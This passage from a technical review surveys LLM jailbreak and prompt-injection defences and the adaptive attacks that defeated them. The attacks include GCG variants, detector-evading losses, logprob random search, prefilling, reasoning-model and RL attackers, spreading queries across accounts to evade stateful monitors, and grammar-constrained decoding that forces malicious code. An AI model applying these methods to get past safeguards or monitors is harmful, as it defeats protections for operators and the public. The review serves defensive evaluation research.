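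Some of the robustness is real, because the improved search reached only 23% with Circuit Breakers, against 73% without. But the later 100% shows that the result of a suffix search is a poor guide to how other attacks will perform. Nasr and colleagues explain their result by grouping Circuit Breakers with defences that train on known attacks and then fail on new ones. That description fits Circuit Breakers poorly, because the method trains on harmful replies, not jailbreak prompts. Its coverage does depend on which harmful replies it trains on, though. Zou and colleagues trained versions on single categories of harm, and each protected best against its own category.

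### Snare

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to steer the attacker's search toward 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in normal text. It fine-tunes the model so that suffixes containing these tokens look promising to the attacker. The search should then either settle on a harmless suffix or find a working one that can be detected by its trap tokens.

Let ℓ(s) be GCG's loss for a suffix s, and s′ the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap. Four terms shape the search:

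- max(0, ℓ(s′) − ℓ(s) + γ) gives the trapped suffix a lower loss than the original by a margin γ.
- max(0, g(trap) − g(other) + δ) does the same for the gradient scores g that GCG uses to shortlist tokens, comparing the best trap with the best ordinary token.
- max(0, η − ℓ(s′)) keeps the loss of the trapped suffix above η, so that the harmful opening stays unlikely.
- max(0, ℓ_N(s′) − ℓ(s′) + τ) makes a harmless reply N, which contains no refusal, more likely than the harmful one. An attack that stops when refusal phrases disappear will then stop too early.

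A fifth term preserves normal behaviour. The first and third conditions together require ℓ(s) to be at least η + γ, so the training must also make the harmful opening unlikely after the ordinary suffixes it samples. This may explain why Snare still works when an attacker avoids the traps.

Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on three models, using 100 requests per attack on each model, and report that average success fell from 53% to 1%. But the 1% excludes jailbreaks that contained enough trap tokens to trace. In total, 124 of the 1,500 attempts (8.3%) produced a harmful answer, and 109 of these were traceable. The 1% therefore applies only if the operator checks prompts for trap tokens and blocks the traceable ones before the model replies. One attack produced 91 of the jailbreaks, all of them traceable. Snare could trace only 18 of the 33 produced by the other four attacks, including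 four of the nine from GCG.

The adaptive tests used only GCG, and only on Qwen-2.5-7B. Success stayed at zero when the attacker knew and banned every trap token, when the loss penalised traps, and when the search ran for 4,000 steps. However, GCG succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended Qwen, whereas a heuristic search called JSAA reached 94%. A stronger test would have adapted JSAA, or replaced GCG's affirmative target as Geisler and colleagues did.

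Some evidence suggests that Snare does more than mislead the search. If it only hid good suffixes, an attacker could find them on the original model and use them on the defended one, but suffixes found this way never worked in the transfer test. The success rates of attacks that don't optimise a suffix also fell, from 17% to 6% for PAIR and from 41% to 8% for DrAttack, which breaks a request into parts. Du and colleagues acknowledge that tracing doesn't apply to these attacks, and that the training needs access to the weights and takes more compute as models grow.

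### JBShield and its successor

A defence can also monitor a model's representations without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues used a small classifier to stop generation when it detected harmful content in them. Across five tests on Llama-3, the classifier reduced the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, while Circuit Breakers reduced it to 3.1%. However, none of the attackers knew about the classifier.

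JBShield, a more elaborate detector, had a reported success rate of 0% against some adaptive versions of GCG. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, describe how it works and how they broke it. JBShield computes two cosine scores from the representation of the prompt's last token. The toxic score measures how far the representation has moved in the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The jailbreak score does the same for the direction that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one.

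Derya and Sunar's attack, JB-GCG, drops the affirmative opening and minimises

cos(h, r) + cos²(u, v).

Here h is the representation of the last token and r is the refusal direction, which runs from harmless prompts towards harmful ones. The second term is the square of the toxic score, the cosine between the prompt's own direction u and the reference direction v. Squaring it makes its gradient fade as the score nears zero, which lets the search concentrate on refusal. (The paper prints the first term with a minus sign, but its measurements show that the direction it used runs the other way.)

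The attack produced suffixes for 88 of 100 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B. All 88 had a high jailbreak score and none had a high toxic score, so JBShield flagged none of them. The model gave a harmful answer to 47 of the 88 (53.4%). JBShield can also adjust the representations to strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal, which reduced the rate to 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with 40 examples of each kind instead of 30 made the detector worse, and 64.1% of suffixes succeeded.

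Derya and Sunar argue that a successful attack must both suppress refusal and evade the detector, but their results support only the need to evade the detector. Suppressing refusal alone succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, while lowering the toxic score alone worked for 47 of 94 suffixes. The combined attack had a higher success rate only because it produced fewer suffixes.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), takes the cosine with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five tokens. This gives a fingerprint f of 15 numbers. RTV measures how far the fingerprint lies from a group of ordinary prompts with mean μ and covariance Σ, using the Mahalanobis distance

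d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

which allows for the normal spread of the numbers and for how they vary together. It computes d for a harmless group and a plainly harmful group and flags the prompt if even the smaller distance is too large. Plain harmful requests can pass because the model itself should refuse them.

RTV flagged all 164 JB-GCG prompts in the test at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 81.1% of them at 1%. Its AUROC was 0.99, meaning a randomly chosen attack prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 99% of the time. Calibrating it required no jailbreak examples.

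Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, adding a term to the attack that rewards fingerprints close to the harmless group. The best version succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between suppressing refusal and matching the fingerprint of a harmless prompt, since doing the first makes the second harder. This is plausible, but they stopped each search at 600 steps, and 514.5 is close to GCG's usual 500. The factor of 13 mostly reflects how easy JBShield was to break, at about 40 steps per prompt.

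Attackers can also avoid suffixes. RTV detected only 58% of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks and 72% of those from AutoDAN, which is also designed to produce readable prompts. JBShield detected 77% and 97%, respectively. The tests used existing prompts that were not designed to evade RTV, and covered only Llama-3-8B.

### Labelling where each token came from

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes a transformer that takes account of who supplied each token. The application assigns every token to one of four rings before the model runs. Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 is the model's earlier output, ring 2 is the user's message and other trusted text, and ring 3 is untrusted material such as a web page.

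The labels act mainly on attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. A token i normally gives token j a score computed from their contents, and the softmax turns these scores into shares of attention. The new design adds a number that depends only on the two rings:

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the two tokens, d is the length of each vector, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the tokens' rings. Before the final stage of training, B is strongly negative where the user's or the model's tokens would attend to ring 3, and zero elsewhere. A value of −10, for example, would multiply the untrusted token's weight by about 0.00005 before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. The model also adds a learned vector for each token's ring to that token's embedding. Two stages of fine-tuning teach the model first to work with the labels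 and then to ignore instructions in ring 3.

This reduced the success rate of prompt injections to at most 0.05% across four models, on three datasets not used in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data left rates as high as 17.8%, so the design itself made a difference. When Zhang and colleagues set B to zero in the trained Llama-3 model, the success rate on one dataset rose from 0% to 89.7%.

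The evaluation also included two white-box attacks on Llama-3-8B, each run for 2,000 steps. GCG's success rate was 50.7% on the original model, 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% with the new design, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For NeuExe, which exploits the model's internal processing paths, the rates were 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%, so the design contributed much more than it did against GCG. The paper's text gives slightly different NeuExe figures from its table. The adaptive tests did not include reinforcement learning or human attackers.

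Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates to the attacker having "no gradient signal that can shift a Ring 3 token's provenance". It is true that the application sets the provenance label and no choice of words can change it. But the attacker wants to change the output, which still depends on untrusted tokens as long as they keep any attention, and GCG can use that gradient as usual. The protection comes from how little influence those tokens have left.

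The defense also depends on accurate labels. In the training examples and the matching test set, only the injected instruction was in ring 3, while the document around it was treated as trusted. A real application can identify a web page as external, but not which sentence in it is malicious. If the application puts the whole page in ring 3, the model will also suppress the information the user wanted, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If a user pastes a malicious email into their own message, the email arrives in ring 2 with the rest of the message.

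The researchers also tested jailbreaks and report that none succeeded on three altered models, compared with 8% to 41% on the originals. But they put the jailbreak prompts in ring 3 and a harmless task in the other rings. The models had learned to ignore instructions in ring 3, so they would probably have ignored harmless requests there too, such as a request for a poem.

In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is the user and writes in ring 2, which the design leaves alone so that the model can follow the user's instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case. The attention rule would not stop such an attack, because origin labels only separate a user's instructions from a stranger's, and a user's harmful request gets the same label as a harmless one.

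## Attacks that do not use gradients

GCG needs gradients to propose changes to a prompt, but not to test whether those changes helped. If a defence removes the gradients, the attacker can change tokens at random or have a language model write new prompts, as long as some signal still separates better prompts from worse ones. Chen and colleagues' search did worse with gradients than without them against a perplexity filter.

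Users of a commercial chatbot can't compute its gradients because they don't have the weights. They may see anything from the probabilities of output tokens to only a notice that a filter blocked the request, and different attacks suit different kinds of feedback.

### Transfer from another model

A transfer attack needs no feedback from its target, because the attacker runs the search on a different model. The first tests of GCG suffixes on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way.

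Optimising a suffix for longer doesn't necessarily make it transfer better to other models. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models at once, its success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, which they attributed to overfitting to the source models. They also found that adding two Guanaco models to the Vicuna source models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on GCG's optimiser, reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a suffix optimised on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

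Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that whether a jailbreak transfers from a source model to another model depends on how strongly it works on the source and how similarly the two models represent the same text. An attacker can increase this similarity by training the source model on the target's replies to harmless prompts, which a company can hardly withhold from its customers. When Angell and colleagues did this, jailbreaks made on the source model transferred better to the target.

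### Random search on output probabilities

Some companies' interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely output tokens along with the reply. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed that this is enough for a very simple search:

1. The attacker puts the harmful request into a hand-written template that pushes the model to comply, and appends a suffix of 25 tokens.
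2. The attacker replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
3. If the reply is now more likely to begin with an affirmative word, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker undoes it and returns to step 2.

One run takes up to 10,000 iterations, about 1/25 the number of forward passes in a standard GCG search. For harder requests, the researchers started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

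They report a 100% success rate, as judged by GPT-4, on 50 AdvBench requests for every model they attacked, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama-2. Much of this success came from the prompt template, which reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search. R2D2 had been adversarially trained against GCG, but the attack succeeded once the researchers switched to a template containing an example of a compliant answer. Its resistance to one gradient attack had therefore not carried over to a search without gradients.

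A company can stop this kind of search by no longer returning probabilities. OpenAI's change to one interface setting disabled two earlier attacks, and Anthropic did not expose log-probabilities. But Anthropic's interface let developers write the first words of the model's reply, so attackers did not have to search for a prompt that produced an affirmative opening. With this feature, or with a prompt transferred from GPT-4 Turbo, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on all six Claude models they tried, although the judge produced several false positives on Claude 2.1.

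### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

When the only feedback is the text of the reply, a language model can take over the search, as in PAIR.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a system prompt instructing them to jailbreak another model. These models plan in a hidden scratchpad before they answer. Without further help, each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests. The attackers mostly flattered the target, claimed an educational purpose and escalated gradually.

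The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests led to the most harmful score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. The rate for individual targets was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target's rate exceeded 4.28%. Among attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, largely because it kept revealing its tactics to the target.

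These conversations consist of fluent text and need only ten messages. Hiding gradients or disturbing strange suffixes has no effect on them, because they use neither. The low rate for Claude 4 Sonnet shows that a model can still resist this kind of attack.

### Training the attacker

An attacker model can also learn from its attempts. Let π(p) be the probability that it writes the prompt p, and let R(p) be a score for how well that prompt works on the defended system. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's weights θ to raise the average score, and the gradient of that average is

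∇ Σₚ π(p) R(p) = Σₚ π(p) R(p) ∇ log π(p) = E[R(p) · ∇ log π(p)].

This formula only uses gradients of the attacker's own model, which the attacker can always compute. R is just a number, so the formula stays the same even if the defended system rounds values, uses lookup tables or calls separate filters, as long as the system returns something the attacker can score.

### The Attacker Moves Second

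In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied this method and several others to twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They describe all adaptive attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them on the defended system, selects the most promising and updates the method of proposing. They carried out the loop in four ways:

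- The gradient version was GCG.
- The reinforcement learning version trained a model that had no safety training. It had five tries per session to improve a prompt, with 32 sessions for each test case, and it received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- The search version kept a pool of earlier attempts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on them. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10.
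- The human version was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The defences fall into four groups. The first group changes the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds optimised defensive text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

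All twelve defences failed, most with attack success rates above 90%. Among the retrained models, reinforcement learning reached 100% on both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. The search reached 96% on MetaSecAlign, for which the reported rate was 2%. The next table covers the seven defences that the researchers wrapped around ordinary models and attacked by search, with at most 800 queries per case. The fixed attack in the table is a standard injection text that is not tailored to the defence.

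| Defence | Group | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
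| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret test | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini with any defence except PIGuard, which nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed.

Keeping a test secret gave little protection. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading a suspect text. Reinforcement learning found texts that passed this check but still diverted the model to another task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

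These results are mainly about prompt injection, and the study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers on jailbreak requests. Some attackers also had more feedback than an ordinary user would get. The search attack on filters had access to their confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning attack on Circuit Breakers used the probability of a harmful target text as part of its score. The study therefore shows that the defences fail against a well-informed attacker with a large budget. Nasr and colleagues think a defence should withstand such an attacker.

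As a group, people did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% of cases. This comparison favours the contestants because it pools the results of hundreds of people but counts only a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Contestants didn't know which defences they faced, but they could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it worked.

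### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

The attacks in that study took a great deal of computation and some manual adjustment for each defence. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) wanted a standard attack that evaluators could run unchanged on any system, including a chain of models and filters that is not differentiable end to end. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), needs only the text of the system's replies.

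The attacker is LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in gradually, in any order. Given a harmful request, it writes a prompt of 32 tokens. The target replies, and a judge model scores how harmful the reply is. IHO then pairs prompts that scored high (p⁺) with prompts that scored low (p⁻) and trains the attacker to prefer the former, by minimising

L = −log σ(β[log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻))]).

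Here π is the attacker under training, π₀ is the original LLaDA, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as p⁺ becomes more likely relative to p⁻. The improved attacker then writes new prompts for the next cycle. Unlike the reinforcement learning above, this procedure can reuse each scored reply many times, which reduces the number of queries to the target.

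Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker per target on 60 requests from JailbreakBench and tested each attacker on those and 40 others. An attack counted as successful if any of 512 replies to a request scored above 0.8 out of 1. In the table, "detector" means a separate model that checks prompts and replies. The last two rows are Llama-3 models adversarially trained on altered internal states or altered input embeddings.

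| Target | GCG | Best other attack | IHO | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | Not applicable | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | Not applicable | 13% | 35% | 57% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% | 53% |

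On the 60 training requests, IHO roughly matched the strongest existing attack on undefended models and beat it by 15 to 33 percentage points on defended ones. On the new requests, IHO also led on all three undefended models, by 8 to 10 points. The detector blocked GCG because no gradient passes through the combined system, but it only reduced IHO's success on Circuit Breakers from 62% to 35%. Without the detector, Circuit Breakers is fully differentiable, so GCG's 0% success there is mostly due to GCG's affirmative target.

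The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and one trained only on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. The best earlier attack reached 27.5%. However, attackers transferred poorly when the training and target models differed greatly in robustness, and those trained on weakly protected models failed against strongly protected ones.

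All these rates depend on the judge that IHO was trained to satisfy. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of the replies without knowing which attack or defence had produced them, and found that automatic judging had overstated success rates by as much as 213%. The percentages in the table are therefore too high, and the correction was especially large for Circuit Breakers. IHO still did much better than the untrained LLaDA attacker after the correction, so the training did produce more harmful replies.

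### What a blocked gradient is worth

Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, because the search has to turn a smooth improvement into a choice of tokens. They used GCG, a gradient attack, against only one of the twelve defences they tested, RPO. If they are right, attackers need gradients less than they need other methods, so a design that blocks gradients may offer little protection.

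Gradient attacks have since improved. In *Claudini*, AI-written algorithms reached an 80% success rate against OpenAI's safeguard model, compared with 47.5% for the best of 33 existing methods. Such algorithms also raised the success rate of prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign from 82% to 100%, although the injection only had to make the model print one fixed word. Evaluators who have a model's weights should therefore still try gradient attacks.

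Improvements in gradient attacks do little to strengthen the case for blocking gradients, because blocking them would affect few attackers. Attackers who can only use a chatbot already lack access to the model's gradients. Those who have the weights can replace the component that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. In a transfer attack, the search runs on a different model, which need not contain the component.

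### Query limits, bans and monitoring

Attacks that learn from a deployed system have to query it, and the company running it can count, limit and inspect those queries. The effort required is already an obstacle in some areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) said that the institute's experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. The time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the testers still broke every system they tried.

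*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AISI, February 2026) reported that one bit per query, flagged or not flagged, was enough to defeat strong deployed classifiers. One attack took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. That price alone is unlikely to deter attackers, but the number of flags might. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary account would probably be banned, and the accounts used in its tests were exempt. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the company closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts.

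Account bans stop some attacks. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during early experiments, although they had a grant for this kind of testing, and they switched to GLM. But a limit that stops a search with 660,000 queries may not affect searches that need far fewer. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. A reasoning model used as the attacker needs one conversation of ten messages.

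Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out for similar defences of image classifiers. A company then has to compare requests across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while requests come in:

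1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Another model converts the request into a vector, and the system assigns it to the group of earlier requests with the most similar vectors.
3. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model examines them together and decides whether to refuse.

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor for cyberattacks split into innocent-looking tasks on separate accounts. It detected these attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor, though its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. In two months of testing by attackers who knew how it worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers had reused variants of the same prompt on several accounts.

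Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested this design on 35 harmful requests. Attackers saw only whether the system blocked a query. Monitoring across queries reduced the success rate of UK AISI's attack from 77% to 0%, and of PAIR from 80% to 9%. The researchers then adapted both attacks. One adaptation prevented the monitor from grouping the queries, and another made it classify the group as harmless. Success rates rose to 97–100%. The first adaptation still worked at least 89% of the time when the attacker had to guess which model the defender used to measure similarity.

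An attack counted as successful here if the system let the harmful request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. The researchers built the monitor themselves from general-purpose models, and a company could train better ones. The monitor's false positives may be harder to reduce. It blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for a filter that judged each request separately. An attacker could raise the monitor's rate by another 5.2 percentage points by sending 250 queries designed to get popular topics blocked.

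Grouping requests by content can't establish who sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers harmful projects split into questions that are each harmless. It compares colluding accounts that pool their answers with unrelated users who ask the same questions. If the text is identical, a monitor with access only to the text has to treat both groups alike, so it can stop the colluding accounts only by refusing the unrelated users too.

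Monitoring is least useful against transfer attacks, because the defender sees only the finished prompt. Sabolić and colleagues used transfer to get their queries judged harmless. They first developed a suitable text on their own model, where the defender could not monitor their attempts.

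## Restricting outputs to a grammar or a fixed list

Query limits and monitoring interrupt the search for a jailbreak, while a hard output constraint restricts the reply, so it applies however the attacker found the prompt. The most common kind, constrained decoding, began as a way to keep replies in an exact format, not as a security measure. Software that passes a model's reply to another program needs that format, and an unconstrained model sometimes makes errors such as omitting a bracket. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by blocking every token that would break the format.

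### Masking invalid tokens

A grammar is a set of rules that define which texts are valid. A grammar for sums needs only two rules: an expression can be a number, or an expression followed by a plus sign and a number. This grammar accepts 7+3+5 and rejects 7++5. Larger grammars can describe JSON, a common format for labelled data, or an entire programming language.

The decoder, the software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, applies the grammar at every step.

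1. It finds the tokens that could come next in some valid text. After "7+", only a number can follow. After "7", the next token can be another digit, a plus sign or the end of the reply.
2. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, exactly as it would without a grammar.
3. The decoder sets the logit of every invalid token to minus infinity. This is the mask.
4. The softmax gives the masked tokens a probability of exactly zero. The other tokens share the whole probability in the same proportions as before, and the decoder samples one of them.

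Let P(v) be the probability that the model would give token v without the grammar, and A the set of allowed tokens. The new probability is

P_G(v) = P(v) / Σ P(w), summed over all w in A, if v is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code. The model gives a probability of 0.95 to a token that begins a refusal, 0.04 to one code token and 0.01 to another. If the grammar allows only code, the decoder masks the refusal token and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.05, which raises them to 0.8 and 0.2. The model now always starts writing code, although without the grammar it would have started a refusal 95% of the time.

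More refusal training doesn't necessarily change this. If it raised the refusal's probability to 0.9995 and reduced the code tokens' probabilities in proportion, to 0.0004 and 0.0001, the code tokens' probabilities after masking would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

The mask can also cut off a refusal that has already begun. A Python program may start with "I", which could be a variable name, but "cannot" can't come next, so the model has to finish the line as code. Constrained decoding can therefore favour replies that the model would hardly ever have completed. Suppose the mask allows two opening tokens, A with probability 0.04 and B with probability 0.01. Without the mask, the model would follow A with a valid program only 1% of the time, and B always. Valid programs starting with A then have a total probability of 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, against 0.01 for those starting with B. B begins 96% of the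 model's valid programs, yet the decoder picks A 80% of the time, because it uses only the next token's probability.

### What the grammar guarantees

Every finished reply fits the grammar. This is true for any prompt, even one from an attacker who has the model's weights, as long as the operator runs the decoder. (A reply that reaches a length limit can stop partway, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch the mask off.)

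The guarantee covers only the output's form, so the output can still be harmful. A format with a text field for a city and a number for its temperature ensures that the reply contains both, but the text field can hold anything, including instructions for making a weapon. Similarly, a valid program can be malware. Proving that harmful content is improbable, or recognising it when it appears, requires other methods.

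The constraint does help when the grammar permits no harmful text, as in a system that sorts customer reviews and can return only "positive", "negative" or "neutral". A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information.

A user who can ask a model any yes-or-no question can extract a text over many replies. Five answers are enough to identify one of 26 letters, so 1,000 letters take at most 5,000 questions. Fixing the question makes this harder but does not rule it out, since a user can try to insert another question into the text that the model classifies. Limiting the number of queries limits how much can leak.

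An attacker may also succeed just by controlling which of the allowed labels the model outputs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an assistant that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other documents to the attacker. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can then only get that file mislabelled as an invoice. The damage from a wrong label depends on what the system does next, so a misjudged review matters little, but a false "approve" on a loan may be all the attacker wanted.

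The same idea works for some chatbots. A customer service system can use a model only to pick from replies that the developer wrote, such as a link to the customer's last order or directions to the password settings. For systems that have to write new text, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's words before the model writes the reply. In their example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the customer's message, so it is not in the model's input when the model writes the quote.

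### CodeSpear

In all these examples the developer chooses the grammar, but several companies let their customers supply one, as do the popular programs for running open models. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, showed that supplying a grammar is enough to jailbreak a model. Their attack, CodeSpear, sends a plain request for malicious code together with an ordinary Python grammar, and uses no gradients or search.

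They tested ten models on 502 requests from two public collections. A judge model rated each reply on whether it was harmful and whether the code did what was requested. The table gives averages over both collections.

| Models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, Python grammar | Code fits request, no grammar | Code fits request, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
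| Five models behind a company's interface | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The attack success rate rose by an average of 36 percentage points across the ten models. The second measure rose by 22 points, so some of the additional harmful replies were not what an attacker would need. The effect varied widely between models. On one of the collections, MiniMax-M2.7 went from 20.3% to 85.5%, while Llama-3-8B, which already complied with 60.3% of the requests, reached only 63.4%. The researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 87% of them, which is good enough for a difference of this size.

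GPT-5 resisted better, though the attack's success rate on the same collection rose from 32.1% to 55.5%. The model often answered with "pass", a Python statement that does nothing. When the researchers removed that statement from the grammar, the success rate rose to 70.3%. A model could also refuse inside a comment, which Python ignores when it runs a program, but an attacker can ban comments as well.

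### CodeShield

To resist this attack, a model has to prefer harmless code to harmful code, because the mask preserves the relative probabilities of code tokens. Zhang, Lu and Li trained for this with a method they call CodeShield. They paired each of 2,000 malicious requests with a refusal, a harmful program and five unrelated, harmless programs from a public collection. They trained the model to prefer the refusal to the harmless programs, and the harmless programs to the harmful one, using the same kind of preference loss that IHO used to train its attacker. The model can still refuse in words, and if a grammar prevents that, it should write an irrelevant program. Using many different programs matters because a grammar can easily exclude a single stock answer.

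For comparison, they trained models to prefer refusals over harmful code, without using the harmless programs. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the two collections.

| Model | Original, no grammar | Original, grammar | Refusal training, no grammar | Refusal training, grammar | CodeShield, grammar | CodeShield, tightened grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4% | 83.1% | 5.4% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
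| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 84.3% | 34.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.5% | 66.7% | 9.5% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

The first row is the clearest evidence for the researchers' explanation of CodeSpear. Refusal training nearly eliminated harmful replies when the model could answer in words, but made little difference when the grammar prevented it from doing so. The training worked better under the grammar in the other two models, probably because it also taught them to avoid harmful code.

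The last column comes from an adaptive attack. In each of up to ten rounds, another language model read the reply and rewrote the grammar to exclude any harmless code it contained. The attack succeeded less than 13% of the time on every model and collection. But the researchers scored only the reply from the final round, whereas a real attacker would keep the best reply from any round. They also left the request unchanged, so the test doesn't cover a tightened grammar combined with a persuasive prompt.

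CodeShield lowered the share of standard programming exercises solved at the first attempt from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama-3-8B, but raised it from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The training included 40,000 general coding tasks to preserve general coding ability. The exercises don't include legitimate security work, where a model might mistake a harmless request for a malicious one. If the model's output were restricted to a grammar, the user would then receive an irrelevant program and no explanation.

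### Who supplies the grammar

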